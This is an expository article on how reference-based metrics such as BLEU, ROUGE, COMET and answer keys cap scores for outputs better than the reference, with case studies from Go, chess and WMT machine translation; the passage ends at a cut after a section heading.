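# Reference-based evaluation when the goal is to surpass the reference

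## What a reference is and how it limits a score

In artificial intelligence (AI) evaluation, a reference is an output that evaluators treat as correct or good. They score a system's output by how closely it agrees with the reference. A professional translator's English version of a Chinese news story, for example, can serve as the reference for a machine's translation. Other references include the answer key to an exam, a chess master's move in a given position, and the label that a human supervisor attaches to a training example. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam found in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of the field, that almost all the common metrics for machine-written text compare output with a reference.

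Reference-based evaluation assumes that the reference is at least as good as anything the system will produce. Evaluators want to know the ground truth, which is the correct answer or the actual quality of an output, whether or not anyone has recorded it. A reference is usually a good stand-in for the ground truth, but when a system's output is closer to the truth than the reference is, rewarding agreement with the reference penalizes the improvement.

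### Why evaluators use references

Researchers score outputs against references mainly because human evaluation takes so much time and labor. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed *BLEU*, which became the most common metric in machine translation. They wrote that human evaluations took weeks or months and used labor that could not be reused, while developers needed to check the effect of daily changes to their systems. In *ROUGE*, Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation of summaries, on the scale of one government-sponsored contest, would take over 3,000 hours.

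The expert only has to produce the references once. A program can then score any number of systems on the same inputs, and it always gives the same output the same score.

### From word overlap to judges

A reference-based metric scores an output by comparing it with a reference. The oldest ones count shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU computes the share of n-grams in the candidate (the output being evaluated) that also occur in the reference, counting each n-gram at most as many times as it appears there. For single words, the candidate "the the the the the the the" gets 2/7 against "The cat is on the mat", since the reference contains "the" twice. The full score is the geometric mean of these shares for n = 1 to 4, multiplied by a penalty for candidates that are too short. ROUGE, the standard metric for summaries, instead computes the share of the reference's n-grams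 that occur in the candidate.

Metrics that count matching words miss paraphrases. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". The paper's own metric compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to reflect each word's meaning in context. It pairs each word with the closest word in the other sentence and averages the similarities.

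Trained metrics learn from human ratings. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) introduced COMET, which takes the source sentence, the candidate translation and the reference, and predicts the rating a person would give the candidate. For the source "Er ist müde", the candidate "He is exhausted" and the reference "He is tired", it returns a single number. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) explains that leaving the reference out of the input yields a reference-free version. A reference-free metric computes a score from the task input and the output alone. A verifier also needs no reference, but it tests the output directly, for instance by running a program or checking a proof.

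For tasks with short answers, evaluators often use exact match, which gives an output credit only if it is identical to the gold answer (the reference). If the gold answer is "Paris", then "Paris" scores 1 and "the city of Paris" scores 0. A more forgiving method is to have a language model, called a judge, compare the two. The judge sees the question, the gold answer and the output, and the prompt in *Cortex* (2026) has it grade the output as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grading prompt in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) includes short examples, such as one in which "120k" and "124k" are both correct and "113k" is not. The prompt in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) counts an output as incorrect if any factual statement in it contradicts the gold answer, so a judge that follows this rule will fail a true answer whenever the gold answer is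 false.

### Target and baseline

All of these metrics except the reference-free ones give their top score for matching the reference. The central idea of Papineni and colleagues was that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one.

The same text can also serve as a baseline that an output can beat. The annual WMT translation campaigns use their human translations this way. Annotators mark errors in the human version just as they do in the machine versions, and the human version is ranked as another system. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that it came first in none of the three language pairs annotated in 2024. Scoring the same machine outputs by their closeness to the human translations could not have revealed this.

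Using a reference as a baseline requires someone or something to assess quality without relying on the reference, which is the work that references were meant to avoid.

### The ceiling on similarity scores

Write s for the source, r for the reference, c for the candidate and f(s, r, c) for the score. Noh, Oh and Jung (2024), in *Beyond Reference*, state the limit of target-style metrics as an inequality:

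f(s, r, c) ≤ f(s, r, r)

No candidate can score higher than a copy of the reference. Each n-gram precision in BLEU is the number of matched n-grams divided by the number of n-grams in the candidate, so it cannot exceed 1. The length penalty cannot exceed 1 either, so the highest possible score is 1. A copy of the reference gets that score because it matches every n-gram and has the right length. The same argument holds for ROUGE, which divides by the number of n-grams in the reference instead. Embedding similarity has the same limit because no two words can be more similar than a word and its copy.

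This inequality holds even if the candidate is better than the reference in every respect, because the derivation doesn't depend on quality. The reference ceiling is the highest score that a better-than-reference output can get under a given scoring rule. With BLEU, the ceiling is in practice far below 1, because two good translators rarely choose the same words. In Papineni and colleagues' test on about 500 sentences, the same translations by one human scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four.

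Not all trained metrics guarantee that a copy of the reference gets the highest score. One of the original COMET models does, because its score is 1/(1 + d), where d is the harmonic mean of the candidate's distances from the source and from the reference. A copy of the reference is at distance zero from the reference, so d is zero and the score is 1, the maximum. The other COMET models predict a rating by regression, and nothing in their design prevents a better candidate from scoring higher than a copy of the reference.

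Trained metrics can score a translation above the reference, but they seldom do, even when the translation is better. Noh and colleagues took machine translations containing errors, used them as references, and counted how often each metric scored an expert's corrected version higher than the flawed one. COMET did so in 1% of cases, and three other trained metrics did so in 2%, 4% and 7%. In one example, a Russian proverb about a cat that loves milk but has too short a snout had been translated as "The cat loves milk, but the fish is short." With that sentence as the reference, MS-COMET-22 gave the sentence itself 0.868 and the corrected version, with "snout", 0.818.

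### The ceiling on answer keys

Answer keys can contain mistakes, even for questions with only one right answer. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited physics benchmarks and traced 63% of the error cases they examined to the benchmarks themselves.

Take a test of two-choice questions. Let the key be right with probability q and the model with probability a, and suppose for now that their errors are independent. The grader gives a point whenever model and key agree. They agree when both are right, which has probability aq, and also when both are wrong, because with two choices there is only one wrong answer to give. The measured score is therefore

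aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

With 1,000 questions and a key that is right on 900 of them (q = 0.9), the results are:

| Model | Truly correct answers | Answers matching the key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 95% accurate, independent errors | 950 | 860 | 86% |
| 90% accurate, independent errors | 900 | 820 | 82% |
| 90% accurate, same errors as the key | 900 | 1,000 | 100% |

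The perfect model is marked wrong on each of the 100 questions where the key is wrong. The 95% model matches the key on 855 questions where both are right and on 5 where both are wrong. The model in the last row is wrong on exactly the questions where the key is wrong, and it scores ten points higher than the perfect model.

If errors are independent, they distort scores only mildly. The formula rearranges to (1 − q) + (2q − 1)a, which is a straight line in a, so better models still get better scores, but the gaps between them shrink. At q = 0.9, a real difference of five points becomes four. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) contains the same algebra for training data with a fixed share of labels flipped at random. An evaluator who knows q can solve for a, the true accuracy.

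A model's score also depends on whether its errors are correlated with the key's, meaning that the two tend to be wrong on the same questions. Let e be the share of questions on which both are wrong. The score on a two-choice test is a + q − 1 + 2e, where a is the model's true accuracy and q is the key's, whether or not their errors are independent. If a and q stay fixed, each additional percentage point of shared error raises the score by two points. The score overstates the model's accuracy when e exceeds (1 − q)/2, which means the model repeats more than half of the key's mistakes.

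A related bound holds for any number of answer choices. If the key is right on a share q of the questions, those questions can contribute at most q to a model's score. Any score above q must therefore include points for repeating the key's mistakes. On the test in the table, a model that scored 93% would share at least 30 errors with the key.

Medicine and remote sensing have long dealt with imperfect references. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that when doctors compare a new test with an established one, they count any disagreement against the new test. This can make the new test's measured accuracy too high or too low, depending on whether the two tests err on the same patients. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) cites disagreement among expert labelers of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in remote sensing,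 so an answer key that is 90% right is plausible. In Foody's simulations, a classifier no better than a coin toss could appear to score highly against an imperfect reference.

### Different, better and worse

An output that differs from the reference may be equally good, better or worse. A pure similarity score measures how far the output is from the reference, but not whether it is better or worse.

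Suppose the reference is again the flawed proverb "The cat loves milk, but the fish is short", and we change one of its nine words at a time. Replacing "loves" with "adores" gives an equally good translation, replacing "fish" with "snout" gives a better one, and replacing "cat" with "dog" gives a worse one. All three have the same word overlap with the reference, 8/9. Longer n-grams do not always fix this. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE score on word pairs because each shares only "the gunman" with the reference.

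A reference can have a great many equally good alternatives. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, studied the correction of learners' English. For "This is especially to people who are overseas", one annotator wrote "especially true for people" and another "especially relevant to people". From crowdsourced corrections, Choshen and Abend estimated that a sentence of 15 words or fewer has over 1,300 different corrections on average, and raters accepted even the rarest as valid 78% of the time. Even with 20 references per sentence, a perfect system that corrected as humans do would exactly match one of them only about half the time.

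This does more than lower everyone's score, because it rewards timidity. Suppose a system flags a phrase as an error. Leaving the phrase alone earns credit if the flag was mistaken. Changing it earns credit only if the change is valid and also happens to be among the references. Choshen and Abend conclude that a system does better by doing nothing whenever

p(correct) × p(coverage) < 1 − p(detect)

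where p(detect) is the chance that the phrase really is wrong, p(correct) the chance that the system's fix is valid, and p(coverage) the chance that the references include a valid fix. With illustrative values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.25, fixing the phrase earns credit 17.5% of the time and ignoring it 20%. Two existing systems did in fact score above a simulated perfect corrector on a standard measure with two references, and the systems in the study made far fewer changes than human correctors.

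Better outputs can score lower in the same way. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared summaries by GPT-3, an early large language model working only from an instruction, with those of models trained to imitate reference summaries. Raters chose GPT-3's summary as the best for 58% of CNN articles, against 36% for the next system. On standard test sets, however, GPT-3 scored more than 7 points below the models trained on references on ROUGE-L, a variant of ROUGE based on the longest shared sequence of words. The metric thus reversed the human ranking, by a margin that researchers had considered large enough to trust. The raters compared the systems only with each other, so the result does not show that GPT-3's summaries were better than the references.

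The reference-free metrics in that study also failed to reproduce the raters' ranking. Some of them had been trained on the same reference summaries as examples of good summaries.

### When references still work

References work well when the systems being scored are clearly worse than the references. Most differences between a poor translation and a professional's are errors, so the poor translation's distance from the reference is a fair measure of how wrong it is. In 2002, for example, three commercial translation systems scored between 0.05 and 0.09 on BLEU, two human translators scored 0.19 and 0.26, and human raters ranked all five in the same order. Harmless differences in wording also lowered the scores, but Papineni and colleagues expected them to cancel out over many sentences, provided that the metric treated all systems alike. That condition failed in the summarization result,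 because some of the systems had trained on the references' style and GPT-3 had not.

The same reasoning applies to answer keys. On the 1,000-question test above, a model that is 60% accurate, with errors independent of the key's, gets 420 answers marked wrong, and in 60 of those (14%) the model is right and the key is wrong. For the 95% model, the key is wrong in 95 of 140 cases (68%), and for the perfect model, in all 100. A developer who reads through the answers marked wrong will therefore find mostly model errors when the model is weak and mostly key errors when it is strong.

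A decent reference also gives a metric useful information. Researchers assess metrics by how well they agree with human ratings, which is called meta-evaluation. Using expert ratings from 2022, Noh and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.312 for COMET and 0.236 for its reference-free version. Gehrmann and colleagues title one part of their survey "Similarity to References is a Red Herring", but they still accept reference-based metrics for ranking translation systems.

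Even for ranking systems, the difficulty begins before any of them surpasses the reference. Rei and colleagues note that every metric submitted to the 2019 WMT comparison of metrics did badly at ranking the strongest translation systems.

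## Go and chess: predicting expert moves against winning games

The rules of a board game determine who won, so evaluators can measure a program's playing strength without a reference. They can also use a reference-based metric, which is how often the program picks the expert's move in positions from recorded games. Evaluators can therefore check directly whether the program that agrees most with experts is also the one that wins.

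### The same network, trained two ways

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. It had learned first by predicting human experts' moves and then by playing against itself. Silver (2016), which describes the original version, called winning games the "correct goal", as opposed to predictive accuracy.

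A year later, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a program, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games. It started with only the rules and played random moves at first. Its neural network takes a position, assigns a probability to each move and estimates who will win. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore possible continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The researchers trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. They then used the improved network to play the next round of games, so AlphaGo Zero still learned by imitation, but from moves that kept improving.

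For comparison, the researchers trained a network with the same architecture on records of human amateur games. They then tested both kinds of network on professional games:

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 3 days of training | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

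Throughout its training, the self-play network was worse at predicting professional moves than the network trained on human games, yet it was beating that network within 24 hours. Anyone choosing between the finished networks by how well they predicted professional moves would have picked the weaker one.

The last column gives the mean squared error; a network that always rated the two sides as even would score 0.25. The network trained by self-play was better at predicting which professional would win. One sentence in the preprint reverses this result, but its table is clear. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers gave winner prediction only a hundredth of the usual weight when training on human games, to avoid overfitting.

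Agreement with professionals' moves was still somewhat informative about playing strength. It rose as the self-play network improved from random play, and it was higher for the larger self-play network, which trained for longer, than for the smaller one. But it failed as a measure of strength when the researchers compared a network trained on human moves with one that had never seen them, much as ROUGE failed when Goyal and colleagues compared GPT-3 with models trained on reference summaries.

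The 50% disagreement is an unreliable measure of human error, because a position can have several equally good moves. Even the network trained to imitate humans missed 46% of the professionals' choices. The accuracy figures also describe the network's first choice, before the search that picks the move AlphaGo Zero plays. The blogger Gavin Leech argued that top professionals must play suboptimal moves at least half the time, since AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any human and would choose differently on half of all moves. He conceded, though, that treating a game as a set of independent moves was a big problem for the argument.

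### Elo ratings

Researchers usually report playing strength as an Elo rating, which they estimate from the results of games between many players. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two players with equal Elo ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a 200-point lead raises the stronger player's chance to about 75%. In DeepMind's tournament, the 40-day AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. AlphaGo Master, a version first trained on human games, reached 4,858, and the version that beat Lee Sedol reached 3,739. With a 327-point lead over Master, Zero should win 87% of their games. In a separate match with longer thinking times, Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master.

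Elo has no ceiling set by a reference, because ratings can keep rising as long as new programs beat old ones. Human players are opponents in this measurement, so they serve as a baseline rather than a target.

The ratings depend on who plays whom. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against human champions in the calculation because the ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

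### How often chess engines match human moves

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, ran a larger comparison in chess. They grouped games from Lichess, a free chess website, by the players' rating, from 1100 to 1900 in steps of 100. The average rating on the site is about 1525. For each group, they counted how often a chess program chose the human's move in roughly 500,000 positions.

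Stockfish, the computer chess champion at the time, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, depending on how far ahead the researchers let it search. It matched more moves when searching one move ahead than when searching five. Versions limited to 11, 13 and 15 moves differed considerably in strength but matched human moves at almost the same rate. Strength and agreement were more closely linked in Leela, an open-source program that learns by self-play as AlphaGo Zero does. Its match rate rose from 26% to 46% as the versions got stronger.

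A superhuman chess program can match the moves of good players little or no more often than those of weak ones. One version of Leela matched 40% of moves at each of three player ratings, 1100, 1500 and 1900. The deepest-searching Stockfish matched the 1900 group only five percentage points more often than the 1100 group. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg conclude that the way Stockfish gets stronger is largely unrelated to the way humans do.

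This is probably partly because players at different levels often make the same move. The researchers also trained networks, called Maia, each to predict the moves of players at one rating. The Maia networks for 1100 and 1900 chose the same move in 65% of positions. If a strong program matches the reference mostly on moves that nearly everyone would play, the reference player's rating will make little difference to how often it matches.

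Each Maia network predicted moves best for players near the rating it had trained on, with peak accuracy of about 51% to 53%. For players rated between 1100 and 1900, every Maia network matched human moves better than every version of Stockfish and Leela. If move matching measured strength, a network that imitates 1100-rated players would rank above the computer world champion. Adding a small search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, although search contributes much of the strength of such programs.

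McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wanted a program that plays like a person, so that people could learn from it and work with it. Agreement with human moves is the right metric for that goal.

### Playing better than the training games

A program trained only to imitate people can still outplay them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on written records of Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character of the record without being given the rules or shown the board. The researchers estimated each network's rating from 300 games against Stockfish at three levels.

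The result depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks moves using the probabilities its network assigns. At temperature 1, the program plays a move with a 40% probability 40% of the time. Near temperature 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. At 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its data.

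Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a majority vote. A network that has learned its data perfectly gives each move its average probability across the players. Sampling from this average at temperature 1 cannot beat the best player, because an average is never higher than its highest value. Choosing the most probable move works like a vote among the players, which can be right more often than any one of them.

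Suppose every player finds the right move in a certain position 40% of the time. In one case, their mistakes are spread evenly over six bad moves, at 10% each. In the other, they share a misconception and play the same bad move the remaining 60% of the time.

| Players' mistakes | How the program picks | Plays the right move | Matches a player's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Temperature 1 | 40% | 22% |
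| Scattered | Most probable move | 100% | 40% |
| Shared | Temperature 1 | 40% | 52% |
| Shared | Most probable move | 0% | 60% |

When players make different mistakes, the right move is still the most popular one, so a program that plays the most popular move avoids their errors. But if most players make the same mistake, the program copies it and does worse than every player it learned from. Agreement with the players rises in both cases, so the reference-based score would improve either way, and only game results could distinguish the two.

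In the real games, most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until a key moment, when they blunder in different ways.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to surpass them because the players' moves were not varied enough. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. In common positions, the variety of moves fell as the maximum rating rose. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because it covers only three datasets and leaves out most middle-game positions.

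In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the vote with made-up facts so that they could make the errors independent. They simulated 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, and a network trained on what these experts wrote answered more than 80% of questions correctly. They note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a vote will not always help. A network can still surpass its sources if people write mostly about what they know well, or if it can combine facts that no single person knew all of.

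Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a network can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach. By contrast, AlphaGo Zero, which trained on game results rather than human moves, came to choose previously unknown corner sequences over known ones.

### Opponents missing from the pool

Win rate measures strength better than move matching does, but it covers only the opponents a program has faced. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for opponents that would expose weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which also learns by self-play.

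The researchers trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary self-play program uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, they trained another adversary, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture.

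This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at this setting. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

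The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle, because each player has a single rating and the higher-rated player is always the favorite.

Adding the adversary to a large pool of opponents would not have made the problem obvious either. A program that wins every game against 99 opponents and loses 97% of its games against one more still has an average win rate of 99.03%. An evaluator has to look at the worst result as well as the average, and the opponent that produces the worst result may not exist until someone trains it. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before.

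KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped beating new versions that used even a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this and two other defenses:

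- **Training on ring positions.** A newly trained adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65% of games at 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, gives 27% at 65,536 positions. Another adversary beat the May 2024 version 56% of the time at that higher setting.
- **Nine alternating rounds of attack and defense.** The final program usually beat all the earlier adversaries. A new one, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move.
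- **A different type of neural network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and ring attacks still worked.

*ResTNet* (2024) reports more success from mixing the two types of network, which greatly reduced an existing adversary's average success rate from 70.44%. But Tseng and colleagues' defended programs also did well against known adversaries, then lost once the researchers trained new ones against them. Success against one existing adversary therefore doesn't show that the mixed network would resist a new one trained to beat it.

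KataGo's wins against ordinary opponents remain valid, and the attacks became harder to carry out as it searched more. But those wins did not establish that it was strong against every opponent.

### What game results provide

Most tasks have nothing as convenient as a game result. Results are easy to collect. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games in about three days, and a program scored them all. A result is also final, because nothing after the game changes who won. A translation has no such result, so somebody has to read it and judge how good it is.

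Players also agree on the result, provided that the rules cover every case. Human scoring in Go relies partly on the players settling the boundaries of their territory before they stop, so Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero under computer rules that give any final position a definite score. KataGo used the same rules, and the adversary that got it to pass won because a few stray stones kept KataGo from scoring a large area. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them.

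Even in games, the result applies to the whole game, not to each move, so Zhang and colleagues had to use Stockfish's win-probability estimates to find out which moves had improved at low temperature. This works when the evaluator is much stronger than the program it evaluates. No such evaluator may exist for the strongest programs, but researchers can still check whether a program's estimates are consistent with one another.

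## Machine translation: human references that systems have overtaken

Translation has no equivalent of a game result, so researchers rely on human readers. The main regular comparison takes place at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Its organizers collect recent texts, have translation agencies produce the references, and invite research teams to submit machine translations of the same texts. They also add output from online translation services and large language models. Bilingual annotators then check a selection of the translations, including the human reference, against the source text.

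### How annotators rate a translation

The most detailed protocol is called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A professional translator highlights each error in a segment (a sentence or paragraph), assigns it a category such as grammar or mistranslation, and decides how severe it is. Fixed weights turn the errors into points. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023), in *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, give these weights:

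| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Major: text too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral: a matter of opinion | 0 |

A segment with one major mistranslation, two minor grammar errors and a minor comma error gets 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1 points. A system's score is the average over its segments, and lower is better.

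In 2024 WMT adopted a simpler protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA), for most languages. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) explains that annotators still mark each error as minor or major, but they don't categorize it. They then give the whole segment a score from 0 to 100.

### References in translationese

Reference-based scores ranked systems differently from human raters even before anyone found that machines had overtaken the references. In the 2019 English–German campaign, raters ranked Facebook's system first, but its BLEU score was only the sixth-highest among the top seven systems. Six of those seven were within a few BLEU points of each other, and the system with the highest BLEU score came fourth with the raters.

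Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, put much of the blame on translationese, the unnatural language translators produce when they stay close to the wording and sentence structure of the source. For example, the German reference for the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle" follows it phrase by phrase. An equally valid German version begins with the problems in Harlem's churches and says that these problems are silencing the bells, but a system that produces it gets a lower BLEU score.

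To test this explanation, the researchers had linguists paraphrase the references as much as possible without changing the meaning. A trial with milder instructions had produced only small changes. The new references lowered the leading systems' BLEU scores from about 44 to about 15, but they brought the ranking of all 22 systems closer to the raters' ranking. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, rose from 0.72 to 0.79, and Facebook's system now came first.

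The matching phrases help explain why. With the ordinary reference, Facebook's output most often matched the four-token sequence made up of the German for "he said" and its punctuation, which occurred 28 times. With paraphrased references, the most frequent matches were phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia", which carry more of a sentence's meaning.

The researchers also compared three versions of a system. The first trained only on source texts paired with translations. The second had another model that rewrote its output into more natural German. The third used back-translation, meaning it also trained on German texts paired with machine translations of them into English.

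| System | Raters' score | BLEU, ordinary reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With rewriting | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

Both techniques improved the translations but lowered the ordinary BLEU score, so a developer relying on that score would have rejected them. Scoring against the paraphrased reference gives the right order, though with gaps of only 0.2 points. Freitag and colleagues ask whether earlier research discarded good methods for this reason.

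Raters found the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the original reference (81.8 against 85.3), even though the paraphrases were better for measuring systems. The researchers suspect that the rating method caused part of this gap in ratings, because a translation that follows the source's word order is easier to check.

### How the reference ranked from 2022 to 2024

Kim and colleagues collected three years of WMT's MQM ratings and checked where the human reference ranked for each language pair. It ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 and in none of the three in 2024. English–German had two references in 2022 and 2024, and the table shows the better one.

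| Year | Language pair | Reference's rank | Reference's MQM score | Best system's MQM score | Reference segments with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1 of 16 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 30% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1 of 16 | 1.22 | 1.47 | 41% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1 of 13 | 1.42 | 1.57 | 86% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1 of 13 | 3.09 | 3.81 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1 of 13 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 30% |
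| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12 of 16 | 4.86 | 2.10 | 87% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6 of 19 | 1.96 | 1.69 | 42% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8 of 15 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2 of 15 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 32% |

The 2023 Chinese–English result was at least partly due to a poor reference. It surprised Freitag and colleagues, because a reference ranked below machine output was "usually a signal for a corrupt human evaluation". They rechecked the annotations and confirmed that the reference contained many errors. They also suspected that the Hebrew–English reference was an edited version of one online system's output, so one of the five first places may not belong to an independent human translation.

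The share of reference segments with an error ranges from 19% to 87%, but it is a poor guide to how a reference compares with the systems. The English–Chinese reference had errors in 86% of its segments and ranked first, while the English–Spanish one had errors in 19% and ranked eighth. Differences in annotation practice explain some of this range. For example, three people annotated each English–Chinese segment instead of one, which gave them more chances to find errors.

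Many of the errors are also slight. Typos and faulty punctuation were the most common errors that Kim and colleagues tracked, at about 143 per thousand segments, and only 1% were major. Added content that the source doesn't support was rarer, at about 22 per thousand segments, but about half of those errors were major.

### Why WMT's own account of 2024 differs

In their summary of the 2024 campaign, Kocmi and colleagues report that human references were in the "winning cluster" in 7 of 11 language pairs. Their detailed results show eight, and in five of those the reference had the highest score outright. This seems to contradict the finding that the reference never came first.

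Much of the difference comes from which languages each count includes. Kim and colleagues used only the three pairs with MQM ratings. WMT's official results cover eight more, all rated with ESA. The reference scored highest in translation from English into Czech, Icelandic, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, but Kim and colleagues' count includes only Spanish from this group. The gap was large for Icelandic, where the reference scored 93.1 and the best system 84.3.

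Annotators rated the English–Spanish reference under both protocols, with very different results. It came first under ESA, significantly better than every system, but eighth under MQM. The best systems' translations were nearly flawless, so very few errors separated them. The reference trailed the best system by 0.43 points per segment, equivalent to one additional major error in every 12 segments.

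Being in the winning cluster is also a much looser standard than ranking first. WMT tests whether each pair of systems differs by a statistically significant amount, and it starts a new cluster only where the possible ranks of the systems above and below no longer overlap. If A is indistinguishable from B, and B from C, all three can share a cluster even when A is significantly better than C. The winning cluster for English–German contained 13 of the 19 entries, including both references, even though two systems were significantly better than the weaker reference.

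Requiring the reference to rank first, however, is strict. If five systems were exactly as good as the reference, one of them would rank first five times out of six by chance. In WMT's tests, no system was significantly better than the Japanese–Chinese reference or the better of the two German ones. The 2024 MQM results are therefore good evidence that the best systems had caught up with these references, but not that they had overtaken them.

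The organizers took the references' high rankings as a sign that ESA worked well. This check is reasonable as long as humans really are better, but together with the suspicion about the 2023 Chinese–English result, it creates a bias. Evaluators who trust a protocol more when the human translation wins will be slow to accept evidence that it has lost.

### The 2025 results

The next campaign, described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), provides stronger evidence that systems have overtaken human references. The organizers made the test harder by using a model to predict how difficult texts were to translate and keeping the most difficult news articles, social media posts and speech transcripts. The human reference was in the winning cluster for 6 of the 15 language pairs that had one. For each of the other nine, at least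 one system was significantly better than the reference.

Some of the margins were large. For English–Russian, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.4 and the reference 70.5, which put the reference tenth. For Czech–German, the scores were 90.7 and 82.8. But the reference still won clearly in Icelandic, 87.5 to 77.6, and came first in both pairs rated with MQM, English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. The Japanese–Chinese reference had been second the year before. So the references' decline in the MQM rankings up to 2024 was not a steady trend, and the title of Kim and colleagues' paper, which calls human references "no longer the best translation", is too general.

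Some of the nine defeats are also less convincing than others. One annotator rated all the Czech–German translations, and another rated all the English–Czech ones. For English–Chinese, the average correlation between annotators who scored the same texts was only 0.23. In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini scored 9.8 out of 100 and the reference 9.6, so the annotators considered both very poor.

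It is also hard to tell how much of the change came from better systems and how much from weaker references. The English–Russian reference narrowly came first in 2024, but the texts in 2025 were new and harder. Different agencies translate for different language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues point out that these translators are professionals, but that their work doesn't necessarily get the editing that a published book or a sworn translation would. A system that beats such a reference may still fall short of the best translation people can produce.

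### Fewer errors, but less natural writing

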